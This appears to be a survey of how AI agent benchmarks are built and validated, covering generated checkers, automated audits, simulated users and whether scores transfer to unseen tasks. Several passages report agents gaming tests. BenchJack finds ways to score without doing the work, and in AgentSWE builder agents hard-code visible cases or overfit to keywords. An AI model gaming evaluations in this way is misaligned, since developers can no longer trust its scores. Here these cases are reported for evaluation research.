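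Correcting an agent's score for checker errors also requires error rates measured on the same kind of task. On VerifierBench's 80 state tasks, GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted only 31.0% of valid solutions and rejected 98.1% of invalid ones. With these checkers, an agent that completes 70% of such tasks would score about 22%. Correcting that score with the checkers' overall rates gives 27%, still far below 70%.

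#### When errors cluster by task

The formula assumes that every task's checker is equally likely to accept a valid solution. This isn't true when a third of the checkers reject everything and most of the others work.

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, 33 with checkers that accept nothing and 67 with perfect checkers. Two agents each complete 60 tasks. The first completes all 33 tasks with broken checkers and 27 others, so it scores 27%. The second completes 60 of the 67 tasks with working checkers, so it scores 60%. With a at 0.67 and r at 1, the correction gives about 40% for the first agent and 90% for the second, although both completed 60%.

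Such differences may not even out, even in a large suite, because the broken checkers are probably not spread over the tasks at random. Error rates in VerifierBench vary widely between kinds of task, so an agent that is especially good at customer service could lose far more points than one that is especially good at single tool calls.

Repeated runs don't help either, because a checker that rejects everything fails an agent on every run. This raises the agent's outcome consistency and lowers its pass^k, whatever the agent did.

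It is better to find broken checkers than to correct for them afterward. A tester can run each checker on one solution known to be correct and set aside any checker that rejects it. TerminalWorld's trials and TASTE's solvability check both do something like this. The models in VerifierBench had no reference solution, so their checkers probably fail this way more often than checkers in suites that start from a known answer.

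### Veritas: better instructions for writing checkers

Zhang and colleagues developed Veritas to improve generated checkers without changing the model. It adds three things to OpenCode, an ordinary coding harness.

The first addition is an exact list of the evidence the checker can access, with a rule that changes in the environment outweigh anything the agent wrote. In one banking task, the agent must verify a customer's identity and log the verification in the database. The checker written with plain OpenCode accepted an attempt in which the agent never logged it, because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas checker checked for the database entry and correctly rejected the attempt.

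Veritas also provides a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. In one airline task, a silver member asks to use her full free baggage allowance, but the task doesn't specify the number of bags. A checker written with plain Claude Code set the allowance to zero and rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With Veritas, Claude Code found a rule that ties the allowance to membership, and its new checker accepted the booking.

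The last addition is a set of nine principles for writing checkers. For example, the model should judge outcomes instead of methods, make each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong solutions, and confirm that the file loads.

Zhang and colleagues compared the generated checkers' verdicts with those of official checkers, using only tasks and attempts on which the official verdict had held up in their audit. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as wrong. All of these results use the model GLM-5.2:

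| Benchmark | Tasks | Plain OpenCode | Best of seven plain harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas improves greatly on plain OpenCode on τ²-bench, but its lead over the best plain harness is less certain. Two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than the 0.061 gap between Claude Code and Veritas. Veritas's advantage also depends on the model. It did better than the model developer's own harness on all four benchmarks with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but with GPT-5.6-sol, Codex did better on all three benchmarks with enough checkers to compare.

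Some of the gain on τ²-bench comes from knowledge of that benchmark. The library's airline rules come from other τ²-bench airline tasks, and its banking rules are the titles of τ²-bench's policy documents. Without the library, agreement fell from 0.787 to 0.472. A company could get a similar benefit by supplying its own policies, but a checker for an unfamiliar business would not have that help.

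Giving the model more information can also make its checks worse. With the list and the library but without the nine principles, agreement on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode. The model wrote more checks, and the extra ones rejected correct work.

Even with all three additions, the generated checkers' main weakness is still that they reject correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas checkers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official checkers that Zhang and colleagues audited more often made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong work. A generated suite may therefore understate an agent's ability on tasks where a hand-curated one overstates it, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

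### Generating the whole evaluation

A company with a new agent may not have decided what to measure, let alone how to check it. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave coding assistants the source code of 20 agents, in most cases with records of what the agent had done, and asked them to choose what to measure and write the code to measure it.

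Plain assistants tended to measure too many things, and to measure them poorly. When asked to plan before writing the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 12 measures per agent. One plan called for experts to rate answers from 1 to 5, but the code only searched for keywords. A program for grading travel plans counted 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

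EvalAgent, the researchers' own system, gives the assistant step-by-step instructions, reusable code and current documentation for the software it needs. They counted an evaluation as successful if it ran on the first try and produced meaningful results from real data. With Sonnet 4.5, the success rates were:

| Approach | Successful on the first try |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 17.5% |
| Coding assistant with source code only | 60.0% |
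| Coding assistant with source code and records | 35.0% |
| The same, with a planning stage | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | 65.0% |

The paper's summary compares EvalAgent's 65% with the 17.5% for a single prompt, the weakest alternative. The alternative closest to EvalAgent in design, the assistant with a planning stage, scored 30%. The assistant that saw only source code scored 60%, but Zhou and colleagues note that some of its evaluations ran on placeholder code instead of the agent's real behavior.

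Much of the improvement came from avoiding programming errors. Without current documentation, EvalAgent's success rate dropped to 20%, mainly because its code used outdated model names. An evaluation counts as successful here if it runs and produces informative numbers, so it can still grade agents wrongly. VerifierBench and the Veritas experiments, by contrast, test whether the verdicts are right.

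#### How well a model judge agreed with experts

Zhou and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge which of two evaluations was better. Three experts compared 40 pairs, and the judge picked the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 (97.5%). On the 200 narrower questions, such as which evaluation had the better code, it agreed with them 75% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the model agreed with the experts on the specific questions less often than a judge that always chose EvalAgent would have. The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of their judgments, so such a judge would have agreed with them about 80% of the time. The model's agreement was 97.5% on whether the measures were relevant but only 50% on the quality of the plans, with three possible answers including a tie.

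The judge was also inconsistent. In three runs on the same pairs, it gave the same answer every time in only 76.3% of cases. A tester who uses such a judge should report how often it agrees with people on each question, how often always giving the same answer would be right, and how often the judge repeats its answer across runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes more generally that every judge added to an evaluation must also be validated.

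### Automated audits of existing benchmarks

Models can also look for faults in existing checkers and tasks. Experts spent many hours auditing τ-bench and SWE-bench by hand, and few benchmarks get that much attention.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, checker and environment together and has it look for contradictions between them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction specifies a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another instruction requires a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the checker looks for their ordinary names, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 such defects, which experts had missed in several rounds of review.

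A fairer test of BenchGuard uses faults that people had found independently. Experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks from BixBench, a biology benchmark, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together exactly identified 20 of the issues (83.3%), while the best single model found 13 (54.2%). The full audit by all five models cost less than $15.

Together the models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and 272 of these didn't match any expert's revision. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 in less than an hour and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency. Those 24 came down to five separate problems. All five models caught one of them, in which the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. Most of the other unmatched findings were minor or debatable, so the tool saves experts a lot of searching, but they still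 have to decide which tasks to remove.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran a similar tool, ABA, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of tasks that test agents or tool use, and 14.1% of coding tasks. To test ABA, the researchers compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 with 21 issues that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently, and it had found 14 of them. ABA also flagged tasks that the maintainers had not changed. The researchers reviewed 11 of those findings by hand and found eight fully correct.

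The 25.7% is a rough estimate, although missed faults and false alarms partly offset each other in the overall count. ABA had access to records of agents' attempts in the Terminal-Bench comparison, but not in the large survey.

COBA, the tool described in *AgentSuite*, also looks for mismatches between the request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring, by combining fixed rules with a model's review. Its developers report that its findings closely match those of expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used BenchJack to look for ways of scoring well without doing the work, and found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. Through repeated repairs, they reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four of those benchmarks.

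An auditor's claim is much more convincing if someone can demonstrate it by running the checker. Zhang and colleagues did this for 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. One model read the checkers and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute them, which left 158. The researchers then built test solutions for 70 of these and ran them. The tests confirmed 36 defects and refuted two. One test failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment.

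The confirmed defects affected 27 of the 82 tasks. One checker for a data-processing task compares five totals but does not check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks when every transaction is assigned to an unknown customer. Another gives zero to a script written in the standard syntax for the software it controls.

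## Simulated users compared with people

A correct checker doesn't help if the customer in a test conversation asks for the wrong thing. Two studies from early 2026 tested how much the results change when people play the customer instead of a language model.

### How a simulated user works

The model that plays a τ-bench customer, such as Yusuf Rossi in the exchange task, follows instructions hidden from the agent. Yao and colleagues prompt it to reveal information gradually and not to make anything up. It sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, so its only information about what the agent has done comes from the agent's messages. When it judges the request resolved, it writes a stop marker, which ends the conversation and starts the checker.

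A fixed script can't play the user, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will ask. Hiring people for every run would be expensive, since testing ten agents five times on 50 airline tasks takes 2,500 conversations. Curated suites such as τ-bench and generated ones such as TASTE therefore both rely on simulators, and a simulator's mistakes can count against the agent. In *ARGUS* (2026), existing simulators broke the constraints in their instructions at rates of 39.3–46.6% on retail tasks, compared with 21.7% for the paper's own simulator.

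### 451 people on τ-bench

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Participants read the task instructions, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. Three people did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

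The models were generally more polite and more forthcoming than people. GPT-4o is typical:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Include a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, erred in other ways. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 order numbers and other identifiers, compared with 2.6 for people, and it rarely sounded unsure.

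In one task, a participant returning an air purifier identified himself as "Daiki Johnson 80273", couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. The simulated user, GPT-4o, gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else the agent could do. Models also used less accusatory language than people, but this was measured by matching words in all of a customer's messages, so it doesn't isolate reactions to the agent's errors.

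The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, but less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions, so a simulator that makes an agent's job harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

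Models also generally rated the conversations higher than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, although it rated task completion slightly lower.

Participants often disagreed with the automatic pass-or-fail score. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the checker failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Some of these disagreements probably come from errors in τ-bench's answer key, which the study left in place. But participants can be wrong too, for example by not noticing that a refund went to the wrong card. The checker also gives the same pass to a completed exchange and a correctly explained refusal. Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

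### Participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulators represent some people better than others. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each divided into three age ranges. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o.

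Changing only the simulator changed the agent's score. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. With either simulator, scores across repeated runs had a standard deviation of more than three points, so part of this gap may be chance.

To compare simulated results with human ones, the researchers sorted the 18 tasks into six levels according to how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. They then calculated a calibration error:

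$$\text{Calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| \text{success with people}_i - \text{success with simulator}_i \right|$$

Here w_i is the share of human conversations at level i. For American participants, the error was 15.1 points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulator, because errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

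Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. The agent's success rate on that task with people would then look surprisingly high. Likewise, the agent was lucky on some of the tasks it solved in all five runs, and would appear to do worse on them with people. Sorting the tasks with one set of simulated runs and comparing the results with people against a second set would have avoided this.

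The differences between groups of speakers are more convincing, because every group was compared with the same simulated results. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the tasks attempted by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those attempted by AAVE speakers, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The overall difference between dialects remained statistically significant after accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The two groups also differed in race, so the study can't show that dialect itself was the cause. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no significant differences between countries.

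The reasons for failure also differed. In a review of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent alone was blamed for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was blamed for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who read only simulated failures might focus on improving tool calls and miss that customers misunderstand the agent.

### Why the two studies disagree

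Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulators mostly make an agent's job too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Seshadri and colleagues used equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level, including three tasks that the agent had never solved with the simulator, where a simulated score of zero could err only by being too low. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used every task and measured difficulty by average success across all 31 simulators, which is less affected by luck. Their agent also used a newer model, which probably explains some of its higher success with people.

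GPT-5 also screened out conversations in which participants had played their roles badly. This removes careless participants but may also remove some of the confusion that real customers bring. If customers cause most failures, as they did in *Lost in Simulation*, such screening could raise the human success rate considerably.

The two calibration errors are also hard to compare because only one has a human baseline. With GPT-4o as the simulator, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured an error of 9.6 points, and they measured 8.1 points between different groups of people doing the same tasks. By this measure, GPT-4o was almost as close to people as people were to each other, despite its very different style. It is unclear how much of the 15.1 points that Seshadri and colleagues measured is ordinary variation between people.

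### Customers who can walk away

Both studies paid people to pursue an assigned goal, so neither could test whether simulators lose interest as real customers do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A model was given each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model judged how close the real and simulated customers were to buying.

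The simulator closely matched customers who eventually paid, but it made those who never paid too receptive. In that second group, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages seemed to come from someone considering the purchase, versus 40.1% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the average error, but mostly by making the simulated buyers less interested too. A sales agent tested this way would seem to have many more promising customers than it really had.

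τ-bench's customers can't abandon their goals either. This matters less for someone who needs a refund than for someone deciding whether to buy, but real customers do sometimes give up on a slow support agent.

### Scores and rankings

A company choosing between agents may not mind if a simulator inflates every score equally. But agents differ in how much they benefit from an easy customer. Suppose 60% of real customers explain their requests clearly and 40% are vague, while a simulator is clear 95% of the time:

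| Agent | Success with clear customers | Success with vague customers | Score with people | Score with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 66.0% | 69.5% |

The simulator adds 3.5 points to the scores of both B and C, so it measures the gap between them correctly. But it adds 17.5 points to A's score, which moves A from second place to first. A company that relied on the simulator would choose A, which fails most vague customers.

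Neither τ-bench study can show how often this happens, because each had people talk to only one agent. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models manage people's emotions, offers some evidence. Each of its two simulators favored its own underlying model. Their rankings had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking based on human judgments, so they broadly agreed with it but placed several models quite differently.

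*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of a card-delivery agent at the Brazilian bank Nubank. The simulator, Snowglobe, correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, a random ordering would do at least this well one time in six. A simpler simulator with similar background information ranked the best version last. Employees of Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, co-wrote the paper.

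Snowglobe's simulated customers were also too talkative, writing at least 200 words in 14.9% of conversations, compared with 0.1% for real customers. An unrealistic style doesn't always change the results much. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), people's answers to a robot agent averaged 4.3 words and the simulator's averaged 30.2, yet the agent completed 27 of 50 tasks with people and 29 with the simulator.

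### Calibrating simulators against people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons because simulators are fast and repeatable. At Nubank, 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average. In *SAGE* (2025), simulated conversations also revealed more distinct bugs than a similar number of real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose using simulators to compare agents first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold. They should also use separate human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and a diverse group of people.

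A small human sample can reveal only large errors. With 100 human conversations, an agent's success rate has a standard error of about five points. That is enough to detect the 14-point inflation from the most lenient simulator, but not to rank two agents that are a few points apart. Subtracting a fixed correction from every simulated score isn't safe. In the example above, the correction measured on agent B would be 3.5 points, but agent A's score needs a correction of 17.5 points.

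Changing the simulator's prompt has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's politeness, calibration improved for AAVE speakers and for participants in India and Kenya, but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and participants in Nigeria.

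Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested calibration more directly with 483 human conversations from the *Sim2Real* study. Their method, CUE, converts a finished conversation into written commands that describe how the person behaved, and a model then plays the customer by following them. These are the gaps between the agent's success rate with each simulator and its 61% success rate with people:

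| Model playing the customer | No persona | CUE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points |

CUE therefore helped one model, made no difference to another and made the third much worse. Another method, PPol, made Gemini's behavior the most natural by one measure but produced a 34-point gap. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that developers should check outcomes directly instead of assuming that a more human-like simulator gives more accurate results. They tested only one agent, so they couldn't check whether CUE improves rankings.

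Training on real conversations can make simulators much more convincing to people. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats. Human judges could barely distinguish the best model's conversations from real ones, although a program trained to tell them apart was right 97.7% of the time. The study didn't test whether using these simulators would make agents' scores more accurate.

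Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured a practical benefit of training simulators on real users' messages, though they used the simulators to train assistants, not test them. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with such a simulator won 58% of comparisons with the original assistant, while one trained with a role-playing simulator won 51%.

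Measures of realism can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator ten faults, such as approving broken work or favoring one agent, to test four published sets of measures. The best two detected six faults, and the set adapted from the *Sim2Real* study detected none. All four missed the favoritism, even though it changed agents' scores and ranks. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed those measures with these faults in mind.

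They also compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions. Their own simulator behaved most like the real users, but the one from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier study of tutoring and writing assistants, produced the ranking of agents closest to a reference ranking.

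## Whether scores carry over to unseen tasks and real work

Companies test agents to predict how they will do on tasks outside the test, and a test's predictive validity is how accurate those predictions are. A test that scores every agent too high can still be useful if it ranks them correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a company choosing between agents, but a company deciding whether any agent is good enough also needs roughly accurate scores.

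### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks.

The airline results that Keren and colleagues published for TASTE, which generates tasks from tool sequences, can serve as an example. These are six agents' success rates on the curated tasks of τ²-Bench and on the generated tasks:

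| Agent | Curated | Generated | Curated rank | Generated rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last column adds up to 24.5, so the formula gives 0.30. This is slightly off because two agents tie on the curated tasks. The exact value is 0.29, the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

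The two suites rank these agents quite differently. Agent 6 does best on both. Agent 1 ties with it on the curated tasks but comes fourth on the generated ones, behind the agent that came last on the curated tasks. Nobody has checked either ranking against results in deployment, so the low correlation between the suites doesn't show which one a company should trust.

Some of the disagreement is probably chance. Each suite has only 50 airline tasks, so a score can have a standard error of about seven points, and the four lowest curated scores are within nine points of each other. Sampling noise would push the correlation below 1 even if both suites measured the same ability. With only six agents, a correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.9.

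### A contest with hidden tests

Contests with a hidden evaluation offer a more direct test, because teams can't tailor their agents to tasks they never see. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 149-team contest that used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. The correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution track.

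These are small samples for estimating a correlation. For the execution track, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the hidden ranking could have partly reversed the public one or moderately agreed with it. Patel and colleagues treat this result as suggestive only. For the planning track, the usual approximation gives an interval of about 0.36 to 0.87, which excludes zero. Estimating a correlation of 0.69 to within 0.1 would take about 110 teams.

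Even in the planning track, hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones, so a team could keep its rank even if its public score overstated its agent's ability. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores, which left many teams tied.

The contest's report, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), suggests that the result in the execution track was weak partly because scores there varied much less than in planning. When scores are close together, a few lucky tasks can reorder the teams. The report also finds a correlation of 0.41 between teams' best planning and best execution scores (p = 0.21, which implies about 11 teams). This is too uncertain to show whether teams that planned well also executed well.

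Rankings can differ between benchmarks too. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six dissimilar agent benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

### Three proposed tests of transfer

Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank agents partly by how well their positions carry over to new tasks, and they propose three ways to test this. The least demanding is to split a benchmark at random and compare the agents' rankings on the two parts. Because both parts contain the same kinds of task, matching rankings are only weak evidence that they will hold on new tasks, but a mismatch would be a serious problem.

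A harder test leaves out each of AssetOpsBench's six subsets in turn and checks whether the ranking from the other five still holds on the omitted one, for example hydraulic pumps. The hardest test uses perturbations like those in ReliabilityBench and similar suites, such as renaming "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06".

The paper also states what results would refute its position. Among other things, it predicts that old and new rankings will have a correlation below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. It proposes a score that subtracts penalties for unstable results from an agent's average, and predicts that ranking agents by this score will produce a different top ten than ranking them by the plain average.

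Both predictions are easy to satisfy. Chance alone can push a correlation below 0.85 when there are few agents or their scores are close, so a tester should first measure the correlation between two runs of the same test. For the top ten, the paper divides the number of agents on both lists by the number on at least one list and requires a result below 0.85. Replacing one agent is enough to meet this requirement, because the lists then share nine agents out of eleven, which gives 0.82.

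The paper reports no new controlled experiments and describes the existing evidence for its position as "too thin to confirm" it. All three tests use only benchmark tasks, so an agent could keep its rank in every one and still do badly in a real plant whose operators ask for things the benchmark leaves out.

### The same benchmark written by people and by a model

Curated and generated suites usually differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their scores differ. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison between two reading benchmarks and new versions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to the original specifications. CondaQA tests whether models understand negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Both include small edits that change the correct answer. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything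 a man owns except a guitar and a car. In the edited version, it destroys the guitar too, so he can no longer play it.

Getting valid questions from the model took several rounds of prompting and filtering. In the final samples, one of the paper's authors judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and human-written items. For CondaQA, they rated 64.5% of the generated questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones valid. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. With only 31 or 32 questions of each kind, these differences amount to one or two questions, so the generated and human-written questions were about equally valid. The results for the edits were mixed.

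But the generated versions were easier. For CondaQA, the scores below are the percentage of correct answers. For DROP, they measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
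| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, the five models rank in the same order on both versions (ρ = 1), although every score is 17 to 24 points higher on the generated one. On CondaQA, GPT-4o goes from last to first and ρ is −0.3. The same researchers, using the same generating model, can therefore produce one benchmark that preserves the original ranking and another that does not.

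Gill and colleagues also scored CondaQA more strictly, counting a question only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions of the passage. By that measure, Llama did worse on the generated items, falling from first place with 51.2% to last with 36.4%. This is the main exception to the finding that generated items are easier, but the percentages match totals of only 43 and 44 questions, so the drop could be chance.

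Part of the difference in difficulty may come from the filtering. Three people answered each generated question, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed, which removed confusing questions. The researchers also wonder whether the detailed prompts that made the questions valid made them easier too.

In τ^c-Bench, by contrast, the generated agent tasks were much harder than the hand-written ones, probably mostly because a model had rewritten the customers so that they would mislead the agent. The difficulty of a generated suite seems to depend largely on whether its developers ask for difficult tasks. An agent's average score reflects that choice as well as the agent's ability, so the average alone poorly predicts success with real customers.

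### Visible examples and unseen cases

Developers often test an agent on a few examples before deploying it. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading such tests can be when the developer is itself an AI. In each of its 25 tasks, a coding agent called the builder has to create a new agent, add features to an existing one, or raise an agent's score on a known benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the task materials, and the researchers revised them.

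In the ten creation tasks, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases that it can test on as it works. The researchers then run the finished agent on six cases the builder has never seen, and a language model grades the results against the requirement. Five builders each attempted every task, for 50 runs in total. In 11 of these, the builder's last score on the visible cases was at least 90 out of 100, but the finished agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

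The gap is too large to be chance, but overfitting to the examples explains only part of it. One builder hard-coded its two example cases. The unseen cases are also designed to test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so even without hard-coding, a score on the examples reflects only part of what the agent must do. Many of the agents also didn't work. The researchers traced 270 runs on unseen cases, and 157 produced no valid result, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

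The five optimization tasks allow a fairer comparison because the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. On these tasks, the builders raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. On the PinchBench benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for each kind of task it could see and chose among them by keyword. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones. The procedure also kept the version with the highest score on visible cases, which favors versions that scored well by chance and widens the gap somewhat.

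On two creation tasks, giving the builder two examples instead of none raised the average score on unseen cases by about 30 points, but four examples were no better than two. Reviewing the source code did little to predict which agents would score zero. Excluding the weakest builder, a language model that reviewed the code gave an average of 44.2 to agents that then scored zero and 45.8 to the rest.

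Results also varied widely when the same builder repeated the same task. In three attempts to add a feature to a tutoring agent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Someone who commissions an agent this way has to test the one they receive, because the builder's scores on other attempts are a poor guide to how well it works.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project won't necessarily use a patch that passes its tests. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project, also care whether the code is readable and fits in with the rest. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 tasks, and nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.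 The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers' decisions vary, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had accepted years before. This time they accepted 68%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the models' test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have been rejected. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some patches were rejected for style, but others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught.

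Test scores also didn't reflect a difference in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse.

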